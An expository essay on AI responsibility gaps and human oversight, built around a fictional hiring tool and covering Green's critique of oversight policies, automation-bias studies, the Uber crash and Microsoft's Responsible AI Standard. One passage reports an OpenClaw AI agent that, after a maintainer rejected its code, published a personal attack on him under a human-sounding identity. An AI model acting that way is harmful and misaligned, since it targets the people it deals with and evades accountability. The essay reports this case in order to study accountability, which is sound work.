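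- A public accountability gap means that citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for instance because programmers at a private contractor now make choices that case officers used to make.
- An active responsibility gap means that the people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

An oversight record is probably most useful against the active responsibility gap, because people write it while they can still prevent the harm. If it assigns testing with scanned documents to the product manager, she can no longer assume somebody else will do it. The record can also help with explanations by requiring Firm A to show recruiters the reasons for a score. It cannot make a blameless person culpable, but Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that AI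 leaves gaps in accountability and active responsibility but none in culpability, so this limit may matter less than Matthias's argument suggests.

Some philosophers would leave certain gaps in responsibility open. In a 2016 paper that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Society accepts this, and they think it can also accept some AI failures for which nobody is to blame, provided that the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

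The condition about each person matters in hiring. Suppose recruiters working alone would wrongly reject 60 qualified applicants a year, five of whom have scanned certificates. With the tool, they would wrongly reject only 20, but 15 of those would have scanned certificates. There would be 40 fewer errors overall, but applicants with scans would be three times as likely to be wrongly rejected as before. Since Firm A could make the tool read scans, Simpson and Müller's conditions would not excuse the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but object that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care for AI. They also worry that a standard of technical feasibility would leave the decision to engineers.

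The philosopher John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important, weigh heavily on whoever has to make them. Delegating such a choice to a machine could relieve people of part of that burden. This might apply to allocating the last intensive-care bed, but not to the nurse's case, because reading her licence would have sacrificed nothing important.

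### Accepting responsibility in advance

When Firm A's head of product signs the oversight record before release, she seems to become responsible for the system's outcomes simply by agreeing to be. The practice of naming an accountable owner works only if people can become responsible this way.

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued that a person can accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous system does, using autonomous weapons as their example. A sufficiently senior commander could write a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did, and would have to do so as a condition of holding the command. Champagne and Tonkens compared this to a patient who consents to an operation and so accepts some of its risks, and to an employee who takes on new duties along with a job.

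Kiener (2025) defends a more modest idea, "strict moral answerability", and offers an account of how a person could take on responsibility by choice. He argues against the blank cheque on the grounds that blame requires fault. Signing cannot make the head of product guilty if she did nothing wrong, and if she ignored a worrying test result, she is to blame whether or not she signed.

The law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma. Unlawful killing in war is a serious offence, and a commander who signs in advance to accept responsibility cannot foresee what she will have to answer for. Letting her decide case by case would be fairer to her, but it would leave no one responsible whenever she refused.

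A signature can create a duty to answer for harm. The head of product would owe the nurse an explanation, and perhaps an apology, help in putting things right and steps to prevent a repeat. Kiener compares this to a promise, which creates an obligation that did not exist before. People who suffer harm have an interest in being owed an explanation, not just in receiving one, because they can then insist on it or let the matter drop. A person can take on this duty before or after the harm, but only if they were involved in developing or using the system, because an apology from a stranger would mean little. To avoid relying on volunteers, an organisation can make the duty a condition of the job.

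The signature is useful even if, as a critic could object, anyone who can easily explain the rejection to the nurse already ought to do so. It shows her whom to ask, and a real apology has to come from someone who is responsible. The first reason is enough for an oversight record. Even if nobody had a special moral power to take on responsibility, Firm A could write the same duty into an employment contract.

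The record should list what the responsible person will do and has the power to do. Signing "The head of product accepts full responsibility for all outcomes" cannot make the signatory guilty of those outcomes, and the statement does not specify any action. A more useful entry would be "The head of product will explain a disputed ranking to the applicant within 14 days, can suspend the tool, and will tell Employer B what caused the error." Legislation and the courts determine legal liability separately, and regulators' senior-manager rules can attach further duties to a named post. If the signatory cannot suspend the tool, she risks becoming a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

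### Tracking and tracing

The theory of "meaningful human control" offers a way to check whether Firm A has chosen the right signatory. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a general theory with two conditions, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply those conditions to responsibility gaps.

The tracking condition requires the people, software and organisation together to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Employer B ranks applicants to find qualified nurses. If it rejects a qualified nurse because of her file format, its process does not track that reason, even though the reviewers have a working override button. The software itself does not have to understand the reason, because a reviewer who reads every scanned licence would satisfy the condition in this respect.

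Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design, development or use who meets two requirements. That person must understand the system's abilities and limits well enough. They must also know that others may legitimately hold them to account for it, and be able to fulfil that role. Suppose Firm A's engineer knows about the scans but doesn't know that anyone expects her to answer for them, while the head of product knows that she has to answer but has never seen the test results. Firm A has all the necessary knowledge and authority but fails the condition, because no one person meets both requirements. It could fix this by briefing the head of product before she signs.

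Tracking can also show that the person closest to an accident was not the only one in control. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors later charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the car's behaviour also depended on Uber's plan to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and on the Arizona authorities' wish to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities both bear some moral blame and owe the public an explanation.

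The theory does not specify how much understanding is "sufficient", and the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for overseers have the same weakness. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present their use of the theory as a sketch for later work to develop. For now, it is more useful for deciding who should sign than for deciding how much that person must know.

### Why nobody may answer

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue in *No One to Blame* (2026) that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". Their database search returned 472 publications, and they ended up analysing 15 papers. They then re-examined 27 interviews from a broader project on AI accountability (13 with technical experts, seven with legal experts and seven with people who study or manage AI's social side)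 and derived 20 themes in nine categories from the papers and interviews. The table applies the categories to hiring.

| Category | Meaning | Possible form in the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams and firms, or powerful firms escape the rules | Firm A builds on another company's language model |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can meaningfully punish the supposed culprit | Employer B blames "the algorithm" |
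| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear, or practitioners do not know them | Firm A's engineers have never seen the relevant standard |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace its origin | A low score comes without reasons |
| Moral incapacity | The supposed culprit cannot understand blame | The tool cannot regret a rejection |
| Temporal rationalisation | Oversight is too slow, or decays over time | Rejections go out before anyone checks them |
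| Accountability displacement | People shift responsibility, defer to the system or lack real authority | Firm A's contract makes Employer B answer for every ranking |
| Ideological rationalisation | People describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern | Firm A tells critics that no one can control such a system |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Speed or profit comes before accountability | Firm A skips a test to meet a sales deadline |

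The categories can reinforce one another. Nguyen and colleagues looked for passages that described one category as producing, enabling or strengthening another. They found 13 possible links and kept the eight supported by at least three passages. For example, involving more firms makes it harder to see how a ranking came about, because each firm may keep secrets or document its part poorly. Commercial secrecy has the same effect. When nobody understands the system, live oversight becomes harder and the arrangements for accountability decay faster. A long supply chain also gives each firm someone else to blame, which one interviewee compared to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failed part.

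The link from moral incapacity to sanction incapacity is logical, since punishment has little meaning for something that cannot understand it. The evidence for the other links is fairly limited. Three passages can show that people describe a connection, but not how common or strong it is. One researcher coded all the interviews, although the others reviewed and discussed the results. The original questions were also not designed to cover every theme.

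Nguyen and colleagues turned the themes into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself). One OpenClaw agent had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It used a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. About a quarter of the online comments the maintainer saw took the agent's side. Using three public sources, the researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

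Whether an AI system can understand, experience or learn from consequences is a separate question from whether it has the characteristics of a natural person who can bear accountability. Firm A's ranking tool would fail both tests, but this would not matter much if the head of product answered for it. Nguyen and colleagues also qualify the word "impossible". They think clear allocation of responsibility can resolve confusion within one organisation, while changing commercial incentives would take new and contested rules. Accountability is impossible in principle only when people direct it at something that lacks the necessary capacities, such as an AI system. Even then, the law can make people liable regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use.

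Two of the themes are direct warnings for anyone writing an oversight record. The first is that practitioners had no contact with accountability standards or did not put them into practice. Twenty interview passages described this, but none in the 15 papers did. A record that Firm A's engineers never read would have the same problem. The second, "nominal responsibility", appeared in only six passages and means that the person formally responsible has no real authority to intervene. Employer B could check for this before it buys the tool by asking Firm A's head of product to suspend a trial version for an hour. If she needs someone else's permission, the record names the wrong person as responsible.

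## When the overseer is responsible on paper but lacks control

Employer B's two reviewers are more exposed to blame than Firm A's head of product. They handle the applications, their names are in the log, and the oversight record may state that they "remain responsible for every decision", although Firm A chose the cut-off and Employer B chose their hours. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that relying on human oversight predictably creates this mismatch between responsibility and control. He writes about government tools, such as the risk scores that US judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant, but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere.

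### Green's argument

The argument has four steps and a conclusion:

1. Many policies allow algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe to adopt without making them safe.
4. They also shift blame from the people who built and chose the system to the person operating it.
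5. So policymakers should stop relying on human oversight to protect people from algorithms.

Green surveyed 41 documents: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial US risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He included only documents that discuss human involvement, so the survey doesn't measure how common such policies are. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes human involvement as a safeguard that people increasingly see as necessary.

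Green's argument rests mainly on the claim that people cannot do the oversight expected of them. An organisation can easily avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. When people do have real discretion, they often make the decisions worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong outputs, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which an organisation adopts a system because it outperforms the staff and then asks the same staff to check it.

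Green cites a 2016 Wisconsin case to support the claim that oversight makes flawed systems look safe. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green responds that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs to be accurate and fair in the first place.

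Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, because he had chosen to use the system and they had chosen to sell it.

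### What Green would do instead

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency first asks whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is, as Green believes police facial recognition is. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.

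Under Green's proposal, an agency that still wants to combine an algorithm with human oversight has to test the combination. Researchers would start with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the test with practitioners. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that people could oversee it and that decisions would improve, and it would keep monitoring overrides afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written justification. Green bases this requirement on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

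Employer B is a private firm, so no council would vote on its recruitment software. But Employer B could ask Firm A for evidence that recruiters using the tool catch its mistakes, and refuse to buy the tool without that evidence.

### Replies to the argument

Green uses "human oversight" to mean only judgment made when an algorithm produces a particular prediction. Much of his evidence therefore does not apply to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many outputs. For example, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 20 sampled files and reports the total to someone who can change the cut-off has a different job from one who approves 300 files a day.

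There are also reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. *Better Together*, a legal article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness in a broad sense that includes accountability and empathy. An applicant may want someone to listen to why she took two years off, even if that person is no more accurate than the tool. That is a good reason to give her someone to talk to, but it doesn't justify telling her that a reviewer would have caught the mistake.

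People would also run the institutional review, and a council can approve a bad tool, especially if the vendor supplies the evidence. Green offers no trial showing that his process reduces harm, and he concedes that getting the public properly involved remains an open challenge. His evidence that oversight policies encourage agencies to adopt flawed systems comes from individual cases, so it is hard to know what those agencies would have done without the policies.

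These replies weaken the conclusion that oversight should lose its central place more than they weaken the demand for testing. If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, Employer B needs to find out which kind it has.

### Do overseers catch errors?

In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen ran experiments in which people judged criminal defendants with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to Green, the algorithm's advice could make predictions more accurate, but people were usually wrong about when to depart from it and used it in racially biased ways. Later experiments have more closely resembled the hiring case.

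In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US screened CVs. For each job, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, the estimated probability of a mostly white selection was 49 per cent without advice. It rose to 90 per cent when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the non-white ones. The advice influenced even participants who thought it was poor.

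The experiment shows how strongly advice can steer people, but participants had little chance to notice the bias. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so any single selection was easy to defend. Participants also saw each kind of advice only once, and the bias would have shown up only across many shortlists. Employer B's reviewers have the same problem if they see one file at a time.

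Professionals did not do much better in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Although they were told which kind of AI they had, participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Participants without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

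However, even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers partly used their freedom to favour the applicants they already preferred. Telling Employer B's reviewers to "be more critical of the tool" could therefore make things worse.

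The best evidence against Green comes from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters get a list of candidates recommended by software, which they can use or skip before doing their own search. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity. In the 37,070 cases where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the software's top recommendations and 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the list. It was 0.88 among the people they then found by searching, and 0.85 overall. When recruiters skipped the list and only searched, it was 0.81.

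Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may partly reflect the kind of job. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is more convincing because it compares the software's choices with the recruiters' for the same vacancies, but it measures only gender balance, not whether recruiters rejected the right people. The setting also helped the recruiters, who did not see names, photos or gender and could search a database of more than 180,000 CVs instead of only approving or rejecting a recommendation.

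In a 2025 study summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors who reviewed the messages caught between a quarter and a third of the mistakes, and missed omissions about as often as factual errors.

According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creative tasks. It also tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the person, and to improve it when the AI was not. An organisation therefore cannot assume that it will get the strengths of both. But the finding does not mean that adding a person usually makes decisions worse than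 leaving them to the AI, since the person is sometimes the better of the two.

Most of this research relies on controlled and mostly artificial checking tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. Real recruiters know their employer's needs and may learn over months how the software tends to behave. They also get tired, have deadlines and rarely find out whether they were right. It is hard to say in advance whether these advantages or disadvantages matter more at Employer B.

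### When checking adds errors

Suppose Firm A's tool ranks 600 applicants and puts 30 of them (5 per cent) on the wrong side of the cut-off. Employer B's reviewers look at all 600. They catch 12 of the 30 wrong rankings (40 per cent) and wrongly overturn about 23 of the 570 right ones (4 per cent).

| | Original errors that remain | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 30 | 0 | 30 |
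| Tool and reviewers | 18 | 23 | 41 |
| Tool, reviewers and a second check of every change | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The reviewers have added 11 errors, even though they left 96 per cent of the right rankings alone. Right rankings outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so a low rate of mistaken changes outweighs a fairly high rate of corrections. To break even, the reviewers would have to correct 76 per cent of the wrong rankings or wrongly overturn no more than about 2 per cent of the right ones.

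The same reviewers would help if the tool were worse. If it got 20 per cent of the rankings wrong, they would correct 48 of the 120 errors and add about 19, leaving 91. Firm A could therefore improve its tool to the point where the reviewers add more errors than they correct, without anyone at Employer B changing how they work.

The last row of the table shows one remedy. The head of recruitment rechecks only the 35 changed rankings, which takes an hour and three-quarters at three minutes each. If she keeps ten of the 12 good changes and reverses 18 of the 23 bad ones, the total falls to 25, which is better than the tool alone. Gaube and colleagues' account of effective oversight allows for such a recheck because it covers risks from human intervention as well as from the AI.

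An error count doesn't show that some errors may be worse than others. Suppose the 30 original errors are all cases where the tool rejected a qualified applicant, and the 23 new ones are all interviews given to unqualified applicants. Each unnecessary interview takes perhaps half an hour of Employer B's time, but a wrongful rejection may deprive someone of a job. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, oversight is worthwhile if a wrongful rejection is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as an unnecessary interview (23 divided by 12). Most people would probably put the ratio much higher.

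This justification depends on which mistakes the reviewers make. If they mostly overturn correct rankings by removing qualified people from the shortlist, they cause the harm they are there to prevent. Employer B could avoid this by letting reviewers add people to the shortlist but not remove them. The oversight record should then state that Employer B accepts extra interviews to reduce wrongful rejections, so that nobody later judges the reviewers by their total number of errors.

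### Does having to answer for mistakes make people more careful?

Employer B might hope that its reviewers will catch more than 40 per cent if they know they will have to answer for what they miss. Psychologists have tested whether this kind of accountability reduces automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

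In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias with two groups of people. In a later laboratory experiment (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000), participants showed less automation bias if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that what people have to answer for matters. If Employer B judges its reviewers on clearing 300 files a day, it holds them accountable for speed, which gives them no reason to recheck a doubtful ranking.

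The result was weaker with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in computerised cockpits. Making some pilots accountable did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors, but this emerged only in a later analysis of the data. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, naming a pilot or recruiter as responsible in an oversight record will not make them more conscientious.

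There have been few tests since. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as further evidence that accountability can improve performance, but finds surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation. Cummings, however, warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids can reduce their users' sense of moral agency and so weaken accountability.

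Accountability can only improve what a person is able to do. Being accountable might lead a reviewer to open an attachment she would otherwise have skipped, but it cannot help if the software never shows her the attachment. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and a reviewer does not control the design or the organisation. It also matters who she answers to. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, professionals put the company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted.

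### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails. That person, usually the operator nearest to the accident, protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. This can happen without the organisation planning it, because investigators and journalists can easily see what that person did just before the accident, while the design decisions may be years old and spread across several teams.

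An often-cited example is the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone.

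The investigators also found many faults at Uber. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before taking emergency action, to avoid false alarms. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The investigators listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. They attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

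Uber reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's definition. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the investigators thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. She therefore had real control in the last few seconds, and it is reasonable to blame her for looking away. But she had no control over the car's automatic braking, the delay or the size of the crew, and Uber had given her a monotonous task at which people predictably fail. The case is better described as a partial crumple zone, in which one person bore all of the criminal responsibility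 for a death to which her employer had also contributed.

Employer B's reviewers could end up in a worse position than Vasquez, who could at least see the road. If a rejected nurse complains, both firms can point to a log entry showing that a reviewer approved the ranking, but the entry would omit that the reviewer had 72 seconds and no access to the scanned licence.

### How people judge the overseer's responsibility

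Two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that overseers and outsiders may judge the same situation differently. In *Don't blame me*, 274 participants watched ten short videos of delivery-drone flights. When something went wrong, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six possible actions available, or only four, two or one. It always kept the right action, except on the last flight, when every action led to a crash so that all participants would experience a failure.

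Participants with only one available action made better and faster decisions than the others, and felt less morally responsible for the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, but their decisions were no more accurate. In this experiment, the support improved performance only when it removed any meaningful choice.

Overseers with no choice felt less responsible, but ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the developer had designed the restriction. A company could therefore raise accuracy with such a design and end up with an overseer who feels less responsible but does not think the responsibility has passed to the developer.

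*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of how people divide responsibility within a team, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. In some versions, they imagined being that employee. The team then made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story showed whose fault it was. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the employee was fully responsible.

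The employee received about 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. In the first study, participants gave themselves 48 points when paired with an AI and 41 when paired with a person. The difference appeared for both serious and minor mistakes, whether participants judged themselves or someone else. In the second study, part of the difference seemed to arise because participants believed the AI had less autonomy, which made the human seem to be the one with a real choice.

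Nyilasy and colleagues used imagined situations and did not preregister the studies. Their scale left out the bank's managers and the company that built the AI. The results show that people shift responsibility from an AI to its human teammate, but they don't show whether people would still do so if they could also blame the developer.

Working with an AI lowered the sense of responsibility in one experiment and raised it in the other. Perceived freedom of choice could explain both results. The drone overseers with one option could see that they had no choice, while people reading about the loan officer probably assumed that she had one. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but if it is correct, moral crumple zones would be more likely. An applicant who learns that "a human reviewed the ranking" would imagine a reviewer with a real decision to make, while the reviewer knows that she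 had only 72 seconds and a score.

### Testing each responsibility before release

An oversight record can prevent some of this if its writers check whether each person assigned a responsibility has the control, information and time to carry it out. This check is shorter and more practical than the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, and it applies to managers as well as overseers. If any of these is missing, the firms must either supply it or give the responsibility to someone who has it.

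| Responsibility in the record | Control | Information | Time | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers correct every wrongful rejection | Can restore an applicant before the email goes out | See scores and reasons, but not scanned documents | Enough for 240 of 600 files | Show the scans; limit the duty to the files they read |
| Reviewers make sure the tool treats groups fairly | Can change single rankings, but not the tool | See one file at a time | None set aside | Give the duty to Firm A's engineers, with monthly figures from Employer B |
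| Head of recruitment suspends the tool if it fails | Can suspend it alone | Depends on reports from reviewers | Can act the same day | Require reviewers to report repeated errors by the end of the day |
| Firm A's head of product answers for known defects | Can order a fix | Has not seen the test results | 14 days to reply | Brief her before she signs |

The answers should come from a trial, since people tend to overestimate what they would notice. Before release, Firm A could mix invented applications with known answers into a practice batch and have Employer B's recruiters review them at their normal speed. The batch needs correct rankings as well as wrong ones, to show how often recruiters overturn a good decision. It also needs to be fairly large, because if recruiters catch eight of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 60 per cent.

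The same cases can be used for training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers practise on examples known to be wrong, and that overriding the system should not harm their careers when managers measure speed. The test should also cover the second recommendation, because a reviewer who has to miss her daily target to press "restore" has less control than she has on paper.

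If the trial shows that recruiters catch 40 per cent of wrongful rejections, the record should give that figure and name who is responsible for the 60 per cent they miss. Firm A could reduce these errors by improving the tool, and Employer B could by paying for more reviewers. The two reviewers can do neither, so the record should not hold them responsible for those errors.

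## How companies record oversight and responsibility during development

Firm A can record that reviewers catch 40 per cent of wrongful rejections only if someone runs the trial before the tool goes on sale. Microsoft (2022) published a procedure that makes such a trial part of development, in version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for its product teams. Microsoft has since revised the Standard, but the 2022 version describes each step in detail.

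### From the first idea to a near-release test

Under Goal A1, a team completes an impact assessment, a structured written review of whom a system may affect and how, while still defining the product's purpose. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team then updates it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. Firm A would therefore have to consider rejected applicants before its engineers wrote the code for the cut-off.

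A team must also report a system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI as a "Sensitive Use" if it could affect someone's access to employment, credit, housing or healthcare, among other things. Firm A's tool would qualify.

Goal A5 covers human oversight and applies to every AI system. It has seven requirements, which amount to the following steps:

1. Name the people who will troubleshoot, manage, operate, oversee and control the system, and write down their duties.
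2. List the screens, alerts, reports and training materials they need. These people must be able to understand the system's purpose, work with it, interpret its behaviour, know when and how to override it, and stay aware of automation bias.
3. Design those features or, if another company controls the interface, give that company guidance.
4. Decide how to test whether people can carry out each duty in realistic conditions, and set the results needed for release.
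5. Run the test on a near-release version and document the results.
6. If the results fall short, agree a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap until the team can close it.

The list in step 2 is close to the one in Article 14 of the AI Act. The testing in steps 4 and 5 is more unusual, because it can show that a well-written role doesn't work.

Suppose Firm A decides that reviewers must catch at least 60 per cent of wrongful rejections at three minutes a file. It gives Employer B's two reviewers 480 invented applications, which take them two six-hour days. The tool has wrongly ranked 100 of these applicants below the cut-off, and the reviewers restore 40. Given the sample size, their true rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

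"Realistic conditions" are hard to arrange. About one in five applications in the trial contained an error, compared with one in 20 in the earlier example. At three minutes a file, reviewers see a wrong ranking about every 15 minutes in the trial but only about once an hour at the lower rate, so they are likely to stay more alert than they would at work. To include 100 errors at the lower rate, Firm A would need 2,000 applications, which would take 100 hours to read and keep both reviewers busy for more than eight days. Microsoft recommended that user researchers design these tests but let each team decide their size and difficulty.

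Firm A has now missed its own target, but it could still release the tool because Goal A5 requires a plan for managing the gap, not a delay. A serious plan might hold back rejections for anyone who uploaded a scanned document until reviewers can see scans on their screens, while a poor one might just be an email reminding reviewers to be careful.

A team could also run the oversight test only once. Microsoft tagged some evaluations in the Standard for repetition after release, including one of whether decision-makers can interpret a system's output, but it did not tag the oversight test. If Employer B's reviewers became less attentive after six months of similar files, Firm A's pre-launch test would not reveal it.

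A separate goal covers predictable failures that could harm someone. The team prevents each one by design if possible. Otherwise, it builds a fallback and records how long people need to start using it. The team also records how long it would take to turn off a feature, or return the whole system to an earlier version, everywhere it runs. For example, if Firm A needs 30 hours to turn off automatic rejections and the head of recruitment orders a halt in the afternoon, the tool would still reject applicants the next morning.

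### What the form has room for

Microsoft (2022) issued a template for these assessments. Its table for Goal A5 has two columns, one for the people who oversee the system and one for their duties. It has no columns for their time, information or authority, most of which are included in the template by Gaube and colleagues.

Teams also rate the human role on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, people only respond to alerts about problems. At the fourth, the system proceeds unless a person intervenes, and at the fifth, it waits for a person's approval. A team can mark only one level for each intended use. Employer B's reviewers, however, work at the fifth level for the 200 applicants on their screens and at the fourth for the 800 in the "not recommended" folder. Firm A could describe this accurately by listing shortlisting and rejection as separate uses. If it marked only the fifth level,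 the form would misstate the oversight for four in five applicants.

The accompanying guide by Microsoft (2022) includes an example of an oversight entry with too little detail. In its fictional case, software predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, and staff use the predictions to allocate beds. The entry names "the hospital administrators and their development team" as responsible for oversight and lists their duties as overseeing daily operations and troubleshooting. Elsewhere, the guide warns that an inaccurate prediction could compromise a patient's recovery if nobody approves the allocation, but the oversight entry doesn't make anyone responsible for approving or overriding allocations. The nurses who would be best placed to do so are among the "hospital staff" listed under a different goal, as users of the output. The entry is a brief illustration, but a busy team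 may well copy its level of detail.

The template has no field for an accountable owner. Reviewers sign it with their names and roles, and confirm that people with different expertise worked on it. At a minimum, the product manager checks that it is complete. They vouch for the assessment, but signing it does not make any of them responsible for what the system later does. One of the guide's prompts, "Who can discontinue the system?", comes closer to identifying an accountable owner, and Firm A could usefully make it a compulsory field.

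### The 2026 revision

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" Standard with two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI models, platform services on which customers build their own systems, and finished applications. The new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses. Core requirements apply at every layer of technology, while scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft can therefore update its rules for agents without rewriting the rest.

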